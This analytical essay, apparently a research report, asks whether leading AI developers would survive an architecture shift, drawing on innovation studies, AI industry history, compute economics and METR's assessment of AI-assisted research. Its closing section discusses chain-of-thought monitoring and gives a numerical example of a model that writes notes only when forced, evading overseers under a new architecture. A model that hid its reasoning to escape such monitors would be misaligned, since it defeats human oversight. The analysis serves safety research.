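People who expect newcomers to overtake the AI leaders can point to Xerox and Kasper, while those who expect the leaders to absorb any change can point to General Electric, which took over the market for EMI's scanner. These examples don't show how often leaders lose. Several researchers have tried to count, but their results differ a lot, mainly because they counted different things.

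### Who sells the new product first

In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) asked which firms were first to sell radically new consumer durables and office products. They started with 49 product categories that each sold more than a million units in 1994 and traced the main innovations in each back as far as 1850. They found 93 innovations and had full records for 64. Three experts scored every innovation from 1 to 9 on how new its technology was and how much more it offered customers. Chandy and Tellis classed the 53 that averaged at least 5 on both scales as radical.

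Firms that already sold the previous generation of product introduced 47% of the radical innovations that Chandy and Tellis studied. Their share rose from 27% before the Second World War to 74% after it. The researchers suggest that the share rose because newer technologies required more money and expertise, and because large companies had learned to divide themselves into competing units. Hattori-Seiko, a dominant maker of mechanical watches, introduced the first analogue quartz watch in 1969 after a contest between two of its divisions.

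The post-war figure is rough because it comes from 17 of just 23 innovations. It also doesn't mean that three-quarters of leaders kept their place. For example, a dominant Swiss maker of mechanical watches was late to adopt quartz, which another established firm had introduced, and was much weaker by the time it did. Anthropic could likewise fall behind even if today's AI leaders did well as a group. If there is a 74% chance that one of those leaders introduces the next important design, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are equally likely to be the one, each has about a 25% chance of being first.

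Later research by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul similarly found that established firms are more likely than smaller ones to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*. This may seem surprising partly because failed start-ups are easy to forget. *Too Big to Succeed or Too Big to Fail* (2012) explains how leaving out failed firms can distort the data. If half of 100 large firms and half of 100 small ones adopt a new technology, and the large firms that didn't adopt it survive while the small ones that didn't go bankrupt, a study of the survivors will find that every small firm adopted it but only half the large ones did. Chandy and Tellis reduced this problem by using reports written close to the time, which included firms that later failed.

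### What happened in Christensen's own cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh studied whether companies survive a new product's arrival, which is a separate question from whether they sell it first. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), they revisited 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used to illustrate the theory of disruption. They interviewed at least one expert on each case and didn't reveal until the end that disruption was the subject.

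| Claim in Christensen's theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Leaders were steadily improving their product | 53 |
| The product had become better than customers needed | 17 |
| Leaders could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Leaders floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven cases fitted all four claims. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) notes that requiring all four is a very literal reading of the theory. A looser reading might omit the claim that the old product had become too good, which fails far more often than the others.

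The last row is more useful here because it implies that leaders floundered in 62% of cases. The true rate is probably lower, since Christensen and Raynor chose cases they thought supported their theory. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the same research, acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative and favours the theory. Even in this sample, more than a third of the leaders did not flounder. Some found that the new product complemented their own, and others kept a separate market.

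The experts also thought that in 30 of the cases the leaders couldn't have responded successfully. Christensen and Raynor implied that national postal services should have offered email, for example, but those services had little control over their prices or labour practices and no experience of running anything like AOL. AI developers are in a much better position, because they already employ people who can build unfamiliar neural networks and nothing prevents them from selling the result.

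Leaders who dismiss a new product are sometimes right. Christensen and a colleague once warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive and would suffer for it. When a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had warned about. But nobody makes 1.8-inch drives any more. Developers who stayed with the transformer through nine years of proposed replacements have also been right so far, though one successful replacement would change that.

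### Why disk-drive leaders moved late

Disk-drive leaders usually responded slowly to new drive sizes. In a working paper covering four size changes, Igami (2013) found that only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

Henderson and Clark would explain the leaders' delay by how the firms were organised, and Christensen by what their customers wanted. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) tested how much of it simple self-interest could explain, using the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which competed for the same desktop computers. He first estimated how readily computer makers would swap one size for the other, and used this to work out how much profit a firm could expect from selling either or both, depending on the number of competitors. He then estimated the development costs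 that best explained when each firm actually moved. Finally, he simulated the industry with leaders who ignored the damage to sales of their old product, to see how much sooner they would move.

That damage, the replacement effect that Arrow described, explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between leaders and entrants. The leaders held back even though they had a strong incentive to get in before their rivals, as Gilbert and Newbery predicted, and developing the new drive cost them substantially less. Much of what looks like a failure of vision in this industry may therefore have been a reasonable calculation about profit.

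The model can't fully separate the two, because it assumes that firms correctly foresaw demand and production costs. It therefore can't represent a company like Kasper, which misunderstood what a rival had built. Igami's result is still a reason not to assume that a leader with better engineers and lower costs will move first. Whether it does depends on how much it earns from the product it would be replacing.

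### Fonts, film and carburettors

Established makers of typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing, had bigger technical problems than the disk-drive firms but mostly survived. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) covers the industry from 1886 to 1990, when its technology changed radically three times. The established firms invested at least as much as the entrants in each new generation but still built worse machines. Even so, newcomers displaced them only once, according to the student notes in StudySmart's *Tripsas (1997)*.

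Tripsas credits specialised complementary assets, most clearly the makers' fonts. A printer that had used a typeface for decades wanted the same one on its next machine. An entrant could design a better machine but couldn't easily supply that typeface. Fonts kept their value for so long that Mergenthaler Linotype was licensing 19th-century designs to a computer company founded by former Xerox employees, as Tripsas recalls in an interview with UC Santa Barbara.

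A font library protected its owner because customers insisted on it, rivals couldn't copy it and it didn't matter which machine did the printing. An AI developer's assets usually meet one or two of those conditions. Anthropic has nothing quite like a font library. Its customers have written prompts, connected Claude to their software and trained their staff to use it, but most of that would work with a rival's model after some adjustment.

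Valuable assets can also lead a company to choose the weaker technology. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, modeled a leader choosing between two versions of a new technology. Suppose one version is worth 6 on its merits, and the leader's factories and sales force add 5. The other is worth 9, but the same assets add only 1. The leader picks the first because its total is 11, compared with 10 for the second. An entrant with no such assets picks the second, which customers are more likely to prefer.

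Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s between 40% and 50% of its patents were digital. But it wanted to keep making use of its film business, so it put much of its effort into products like Photo CD, which stored scanned film photographs on a disc. In 1989, Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging, hoping to make a digital camera that would print on instant film. Both companies eventually filed for bankruptcy. A leading AI developer could repeat this pattern by favouring whichever new design made the most of its existing data centres. Its staff would find this hard to notice because each decision would look sensible.

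Photo CD was a hybrid of old and new technology, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hybrid Trap* argues that such products are often watered-down compromises that leave established companies exposed. Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow found a better outcome among carburettor makers, who faced electronic fuel injection from the late 1970s. Their *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* covers all of these firms from 1979 to 1992. Some improved their carburettors, and others combined carburettors with parts of the new system. Together these efforts slowed the switch to fuel injection by about 25%, or one year, according to their INSEAD Knowledge article *Technology Counter-Offensive!*. Firms that had only improved the carburettor ended up with a small, specialised market, while those that had built hybrids were more likely to survive and make the switch.

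Building the hybrids seems to have been useful practice. *Intergenerational Hybrids* (Furr and Snow, 2015) found that firms which built better hybrids went on to make better fuel-injection systems. Those firms may have had better engineers already, so practice may not explain the whole difference. If practice did help, that would partly explain why Kodak gained so little from Photo CD. Carburettor makers had to get the new electronics working inside the engine, whereas Photo CD left film in the camera, so Kodak learned less about replacing film. By that standard, building a language model like Qwen3-Next, which replaces attention in three-quarters of its layers, is good preparation for building one without attention. A developer would learn less from adding a new module to an otherwise unchanged transformer.

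A company's organisation also affects how it fares when a product's architecture changes. *The Other Disruption* (2017) says such changes are more dangerous to a company than the shifts in demand that Christensen described, and that only newer entrants such as Samsung could seriously challenge the iPhone. It also reports that some firms have survived such changes repeatedly, and recommends an integrated organisation as one way to do so.

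### Google and deep learning

AI went through a change of this size in 2012. Most computer vision programs then relied on features designed by hand, such as rules for finding edges. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train a large neural network that learned its own features. In that year's ImageNet contest, where programs named the objects in photographs, their network's top five guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

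Google bought the three researchers' company in March 2013, even though the company had no product, and bought the London laboratory DeepMind the following January. Unlike Kasper, Google understood the new technology, because it had started its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. The replacement effect was also close to zero, because deep learning improved speech recognition, photo search and translation without threatening the advertising that paid for them. Finally, the new method's inventors were willing to sell.

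Ilya Sutskever, who had joined Google through an acquisition, left at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI. OpenAI later became the first company to beat Google using the transformer, an architecture Google had invented.

### The chatbot Google held back

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. In 2019 Google began using a transformer called BERT to help interpret search queries, so it was earning money from the design well before most people had heard of it. But Google didn't turn the transformer into a new kind of product.

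Google had the chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, worked on a Google chatbot called Meena. In an internal memo titled "Meena Eats the World", he predicted that chatbots might replace Google search and bring in trillions of dollars. Executives declined to release Meena, citing risks to safety and fairness, according to Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Shazeer and his colleague Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

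Safety may well have been the real reason. Chatbots of that period invented facts and could be offensive, and Google had a reputation to protect. But Arrow's theory would also predict the decision. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a program that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. A cautious executive reading Shazeer's memo would have seen both how much a chatbot might earn and which product it might replace. Nobody outside the company can say how much each consideration counted, so Meena is poor evidence for blaming caution alone.

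Google responded to ChatGPT quickly but not very well. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, but Bard was clearly weaker. The next month Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, two laboratories that had sometimes competed with each other. Google's models did not take the top position from OpenAI until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

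Throughout that time Google had its own AI chips, enormous data centres and several products with more than a billion users each. Like a font library, these kept their value while the company's models were second-best. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and to rehire Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their team. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion the year before. The deal fits fairly well with Salant's argument that a leader can lose the race and buy the winner's technology afterwards, except that the real winner, OpenAI, wasn't for sale.

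Google had judged chatbots unready for the public, but within months of ChatGPT's release it was offering one too. It kept its business but lost its influence over how chatbots reached the public. A safety-focused developer that fell behind for two years could lose its influence in the same way, even if its revenue fully recovered.

### Four months to match o1

The next big change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make a model much better at this, and found that its accuracy rose the longer it was allowed to think.

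OpenAI published those results but not the details of its method. It also hid o1's full chain of thought from users and showed them a summary, partly to make the model harder to copy. Competitors knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but had to work out the rest themselves. DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model ready in November 2024. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%.

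The R1 episode weakens the idea that secrecy would protect the inventor of a new design. Competitors who know that something is possible, and roughly where to look, can skip most of the work of deciding what to try. But o1 was still a transformer, and every serious developer already had a pretrained model to try reinforcement learning on. A competitor copying an unfamiliar architecture would probably have to repeat pretraining as well, which is slower and more expensive.

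Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, later than DeepSeek and more than five months after the o1 preview. The delay did Anthropic no obvious harm. It kept its business customers and later became one of the companies that took the top position from OpenAI. A safety-focused developer can evidently adopt an important change late and still recover, at least if the change fits its existing models.

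| Shift | Who invented it | Who profited first | How long others took | Did the leader fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | University of Toronto | Google, among others | Google bought the inventors' company within six months | No |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Google in search, OpenAI in chatbots | Google released a chatbot in under four months but needed over two years to regain the top position | It slipped, then recovered |
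| Reasoning models, 2024 | OpenAI, building on work at Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek four months, Anthropic five | No, but its advantage was brief |

Google profited early from deep learning, which it hadn't invented, and OpenAI was the first to profit from the transformer in chatbots. Teece would expect this for ideas that are easy to imitate. How long rivals took to catch up is harder to compare, because a rival can release a similar product long before its model is equally good, and a company that buys the inventors hasn't matched them by its own efforts.

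### Where the experts go

Shazeer's career illustrates how knowledge of architectures moves between companies. He joined Google in 2000, left in 2009, and returned in 2012 after a chance lunch near Jeff Dean and the early Google Brain team interested him in their work. He left for Character.AI in 2021 and came back in 2024 as one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. In June 2026, less than two years later, he moved to OpenAI to lead its research on architectures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had been waiting ten years to work with him.

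The move suggests that OpenAI takes the possibility of a better design seriously, since it chose one of the transformer's inventors to lead architecture research. It also suggests that leaders can buy expertise more easily than they can keep it, because Google spent $2.7 billion on a deal whose best-known recruit then left for its main rival.

This matters more because such people are hard to replace. Shazeer has said that research on small models is quick, because he can have an idea in the morning and see the first results that day. But an improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and improvements that work separately may not work together. According to Huxiu's description of Shazeer's account, the largest training runs are so expensive that each is an experiment with a sample of one, and experienced people have to judge which change helped. A start-up with a promising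 design would need someone with that judgment, and most people who have it have worked at one of a few large companies.

Some of them leave to work on their own ideas, as Sutskever, LeCun and Tworek have, and Dean now has a new company. Character.AI's founders returned to Google, but Sutskever turned down Meta's offer for Safe Superintelligence. There are too few such departures to show whether start-ups or leaders gain more from them. But they make it unlikely that any one company will keep an important design to itself for long, because the people who understand it can leave.

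### How far three cases go

No leading company collapsed in any of the three AI shifts, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. If leaders had an even chance of falling each time, they would survive three shifts in a row 12.5% of the time:

(1 − 0.5)³ = 0.125

At the 62% rate that King and Baatartogtokh's experts reported, the figure would be about 5%. The AI record therefore gives reason to doubt that leaders usually lose their position, but it doesn't show whether the risk is closer to 10% or 30%. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, although Google was involved in all of them and Sutskever helped bring about at least two.

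None of the three shifts resembles the one that would most threaten today's developers, in which an outsider introduces a better architecture than the one a company's income depends on. That has not happened yet. In 2012, no large company depended on selling the older kind of computer vision. Reasoning models changed how developers train transformers, but not their architecture. The transformer replaced recurrent networks, but hardly anyone had built a business on selling those, and Google had invented the transformer itself.

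The best evidence that a leader can recover comes from Google, which is unusually rich. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, almost all of it from businesses that didn't need the best chatbot, so it could afford to be behind for two years. Anthropic's profits are far smaller, and nearly all its revenue comes from its models. It recovered easily from releasing a reasoning model five months late, but a delay as long as Google's would be much harder to recover from, because Anthropic would have to keep paying for computing power throughout.

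## Whether a new architecture can win without the leaders' computing power

Google could spend two years catching up with ChatGPT because it had money and chips to spare. A start-up with a better architecture would lack those resources and could afford to train only a small version of its design. Its chances would depend on how big the improvement was and whether it showed up in small models.

### Compute multiplied by efficiency

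Effective compute is a developer's training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic has sometimes called gains in efficiency "compute multipliers". A design that matches a transformer's performance with a tenth of the computation has a multiplier of ten.

Suppose a leader has 50 units of compute and an entrant has 1. A design that is ten times as efficient gives the entrant 10 units of effective compute, a fifth of the leader's. Once the leader copies the design, it again has fifty times the entrant's effective compute.

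That calculation assumes the design helps equally at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of an algorithm worth 2 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000 times at 10²⁵. If a design's multiplier grew at that rate and was ten at the entrant's scale, it would be about 29 for a leader with fifty times the compute:

10 × 50^0.27 ≈ 29

| Situation | Leader's effective compute | Entrant's effective compute | Entrant is behind by |
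|---|---|---|---|
| Only the entrant has the new design | 50 | 10 | 5 times |
| The leader copies it, and it helps equally at every scale | 500 | 10 | 50 times |
| The leader copies it, and it helps more at larger scale | about 1,440 | 10 | about 144 times |

In the last case, the entrant's invention has almost tripled the leader's advantage. The entrant needs a multiplier above 50 to be ahead even briefly.

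Effective compute is a poor measure, though, if the new design can do something transformers can't do at any scale, such as learning continuously from its users.

### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer itself may have had a multiplier above 50. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. At this scale, all the improvements together, including the step from recurrent networks to transformers, made training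 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend gives a factor of about 77 at the amounts of computation developers used in 2017. For 2023, the researchers break the total gain into three parts:

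352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The first factor is the switch from LSTMs to an early transformer recipe. The second is a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and the third covers improvements that help about equally at every scale. The researchers' unrounded total is 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors, which grow with compute, make up 88% of the gain.

The biggest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2017 and 2023 are long extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have tuned transformers much more carefully than LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap between them. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they were trying to explain. The finding that the gap grows with scale is better supported than any particular number.

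If the figure of 77 is roughly right, an outsider with a fiftieth of the leading developers' compute could have beaten their best LSTMs in 2017, provided that it alone had the transformer. But in tests on very small models, the outsider would have seen only about an eightfold gain, and might have had trouble persuading investors that the gain would grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A start-up would probably abandon such a design after its first experiments. A leader might too, but it would at least have the compute for the larger experiment that would show the design's value.

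### Finding an idea is cheaper than proving it

Many of the ideas in today's models were developed on modest hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and notes the hardware. About half would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

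The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could now do in roughly a day. Many start-ups could afford that thousands of times over.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, and most of the original papers didn't test their ideas at large scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued, a typical one in 2028 would take around 10²⁴ operations and need about 1,000 H100s. That would be easy for a company with a billion dollars but hard for one with $30 million.

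A team at the University of Chicago reached a less encouraging conclusion for entrants. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the team writes that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". Its preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), counts the transformer and mixture-of-experts models among these advances, but classes improvements such as a better way of encoding word order as useful at any scale. Barnett's figure for the transformer makes it hard to accept that developing it took much compute. The claim is more plausible for validation, because the 2017 experiments could not have shown how well a transformer a thousand times larger would work.

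More recent evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants developed an optimiser called Muon, which Chinese developers have since used in the frontier-scale models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that most progress on a medium-sized version of the contest came from scaling up what had worked on the small one. This is encouraging for small teams, but the architectural changes, which contributed most, were adjustments within a transformer, such as different activation functions or extra connections between layers. The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether small experiments can identify a completely different design.

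So an entrant could find a better architecture with little computing power and still need a large training run to prove that it is better. A successful run would also alert the leaders. The entrant's best chance is a design whose advantage is already obvious in small models, because the entrant could then raise money on the early results and keep the method secret for longer.

### How far the challengers have got

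A fair comparison requires training the new design and a transformer on the same data, with similar amounts of computation and care. Comparing finished products is easier, but it can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of the data and training.

| Design | Largest fair comparison with a transformer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small recursive models | 27 million parameters, on puzzles only | The transformer did nearly as well |
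| Pathway's BDH | About 1 billion parameters | Level with a GPT-2-style transformer |
| World models | Under 2 billion parameters, on images and video with text | Better, with half as many trainable parameters |
| Diffusion language models | About 8 billion parameters | Roughly level |
| Subquadratic's SubQ | None at its launch | Unknown |

Small recursive models run a tiny network repeatedly over its own draft answer. In October 2025 a researcher at Samsung presented one with just 7 million parameters that solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires working out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares. It beat several large language models of the time. But such a network trains on this kind of puzzle and can't do office work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined a similar model from the start-up Sapient Intelligence and found that most of its success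 came from repeatedly revising the answer, which a transformer can also do.

BDH, which Pathway also promotes as easier to interpret, matched a transformer based on the GPT-2 design. Transformers have improved modestly since GPT-2, so BDH is probably somewhat behind a current one of the same size. In 2026 Pathway entered a version with 150 million parameters for ARC-AGI-1. The AWS Machine Learning Blog's *Pathway’s brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2026) reports that it solved 29.2% of the puzzles, with two attempts at each, for $0.0007 per puzzle.

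That is extremely cheap, but Pathway calculated its own cost from hardware time and took its rivals' costs from a public leaderboard, which may list the prices customers pay for general-purpose models. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, evaluated the result, but the research firm Sacra lists him as an early backer of the company. A more useful test would be to train a transformer of the same size on the same puzzles.

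Pathway says it has raised $30 million in seed funding, most recently at a $500 million valuation, and will spend most of the new money on computing power. Sacra gives a total of $44.5 million, though it may have counted an earlier $10 million round twice. Either sum would pay for a fair comparison at several billion parameters, but not for a frontier model.

Subquadratic raised $29 million and launched SubQ in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026). SubQ uses sparse attention, which compares each token with a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. In a text of a million tokens, ordinary attention compares about 500 billion pairs. If each token were compared with only 1,000 others, there would be a billion pairs, though selecting those tokens would take additional computation.

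Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* gives its research model 83 points on a test of finding and combining facts scattered through a long document. An outside tester gave the production version 65.9, below GPT-5.5's 74 but well above Claude Opus 4.7's 32.2. SubQ also scored 81.8 on a widely used coding test, one point more than Claude Opus 4.6. These are respectable results for a company of that size. But weihaoqu's *SubQ subquadratic sparse attention* lists criticisms from the launch, including that the company ran each model only once and published no full technical report. Since the models differ in many ways, it's also impossible to tell from the scores how much the architecture contributed.

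Of these designs, diffusion language models have had the largest fair comparison with conventional models. In 2025 researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group trained one called LLaDA, using up to 10²³ operations, and it performed about as well as conventional models they had trained on the same data. By Barnett's figures, frontier models that year used 100 to 1,000 times more operations. Other researchers have found that diffusion models overtake conventional ones when both are trained repeatedly on the same limited text. But this requires more computation, so the companies with the most chips would benefit most if good text runs short. Inception, a start-up that sells diffusion models mainly for their speed, raised $50 million in late 2025.

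LeCun's world models have much more funding than the other designs, since his new company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. While he was still at Meta, researchers there trained a model, VL-JEPA, to predict the meaning of a text description instead of its exact words. It was better at describing and classifying pictures and videos than a conventional model with the same image encoder and training data. But nobody has shown that a world model can replace a language model at writing or programming.

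None of these comparisons shows anything close to a fiftyfold advantage. One could still appear at larger scale, since the transformer's advantage was also modest in very small models, but someone would have to pay for larger tests to find out.

### Established developers are already switching parts

Large developers have tested new architectures at a scale most of the start-ups can't afford. In October 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter hybrid, with an otherwise similar full-attention model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid did better overall and needed up to 75% less memory for long texts.

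Alibaba's hybrid Qwen3-Next was also partly an experiment. Alibaba reported that it matched an older 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for less than a tenth of the training cost, though much of the saving came from its mixture-of-experts module. In February 2026, the company used the same mix of layers in Qwen3.5, a flagship model with almost 400 billion parameters. NVIDIA and IBM have also released hybrids.

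In September 2025, about seven months before SubQ's launch, DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing 671-billion-parameter model instead of training a new one from scratch. It kept the training as close as possible to the previous version's so that the two could be compared. Quality stayed about the same, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half. Ant Group similarly converted a conventional language model into a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. If developers can often convert existing models like this, the leaders' past spending on transformers will keep some of its value after a change of design.

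MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had built large hybrids but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. Its engineers explained that small hybrids had done just as well on standard tests, and that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. A start-up that could afford only small models would have discovered these weaknesses much later, perhaps when customers reported them.

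University researchers invented and published much of what went into these hybrids. Albert Gu co-invented Mamba, one of the best-known alternatives to attention, and co-founded Cartesia, which sells voice models. Meanwhile, NVIDIA and IBM put Mamba layers into their language models. This fits well with Teece's account of why inventors lose the profits from their inventions.

However, most of this evidence for absorption comes from developers a little behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those three publish little about their architectures. The developers behind them are established companies with plenty of computing power, and one of them could use a better hybrid to overtake Anthropic. Hybrids are also much easier to absorb than a design that learns continuously would be.

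### Does AI-assisted research widen the gap?

The leaders also have AI systems that help them do research. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating how much this was helping Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate.

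METR said a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised it. Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look bigger.

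Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If that is the true reason, the company believes it has methods that rivals would copy if they could.

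The interviews help explain the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Human insight still matters. When an earlier model, Mythos Preview, improved unusually fast, Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

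Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that human researchers must be getting much more than a twofold boost. Progress comes partly from adding more training compute, which hadn't sped up, so compute multipliers must be growing perhaps two to three times as fast as before. To find them, researchers need both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

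rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

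Suppose an entrant has as much labour as the leader, counting the work of its AI systems, but a fiftieth of the compute for experiments. By the same formula, it would find improvements at about a seventh of the leader's rate, since √(1/50) ≈ 0.14. If it also had only half the labour, its rate would fall to a tenth of the leader's. In this model, the shortage of compute slows the entrant far more than somewhat weaker AI researchers would.

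But the formula describes a steady stream of improvements, and an entrant may need only one very good idea. If its design shows an advantage in small models, each experiment needs little compute, and a fiftieth of what the leaders have may be enough. Faster research could also use up the easy improvements to the transformer, pushing the leaders towards new designs sooner.

### Buying the same AI researchers

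Start-ups can also buy much of the AI help the leaders have. Anyone with a credit card can use a version of Claude or GPT, and these models are very good at the engineering a small company lacks, such as writing fast code for an unusual network. A start-up with twenty employees may benefit more from this than a company that employs hundreds of specialists. Start-ups can also download open models, which no rival can withdraw, though these are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

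The access is unequal, however. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and says they use them with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public. The 10,000 figure is a rough impression, but METR's data support the point about stronger models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but the acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included. Customers may therefore have benefited considerably less than Anthropic's own researchers.

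Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models could increase that difference. If the company kept using stronger models for its own research during the pause, an entrant would be buying access to older ones. Anthropic has also barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, although it would struggle to detect a small team using Claude for ordinary programming.

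## Which safety methods carry over to another architecture

Whichever company leads after an architecture shift, its ability to oversee its models will depend on which features of those models its safety methods rely on. A test that uses only a model's answers works on almost any architecture, but a tool that traces attention doesn't work on a network without attention. Some current methods are older than the transformer language model, so researchers have already been through one such change. They also have recent evidence that a method can become less effective while the architecture stays much the same.

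### Reading the chain of thought

Overseers can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why transformers write theirs down. The paper's 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

On hard tasks, a transformer runs out of layers before it finishes, so it has to write intermediate results into its text to continue from them. On easier tasks, it could manage without writing them down but tends to do so anyway. Korbak and colleagues call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. The necessity comes from the architecture and the propensity from training, so a new architecture could remove the necessity and leave the propensity.

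Suppose there are 100 harmful tasks a model might attempt. With the current design, 60 are too long to do without notes, and the model writes notes on 80% of the other 40 because it tends to. With a new design only 10 need notes. If notes always give the model away, the number of tasks that leave evidence is:

| | Current design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes as it usually does | 92 | 82 |
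| The model writes only when it has to | 60 | 10 |

A developer that tested only well-behaved models would see a fall from 92 to 82 and might consider it acceptable. But the same change would remove five-sixths of the protection against a model trying to hide something.

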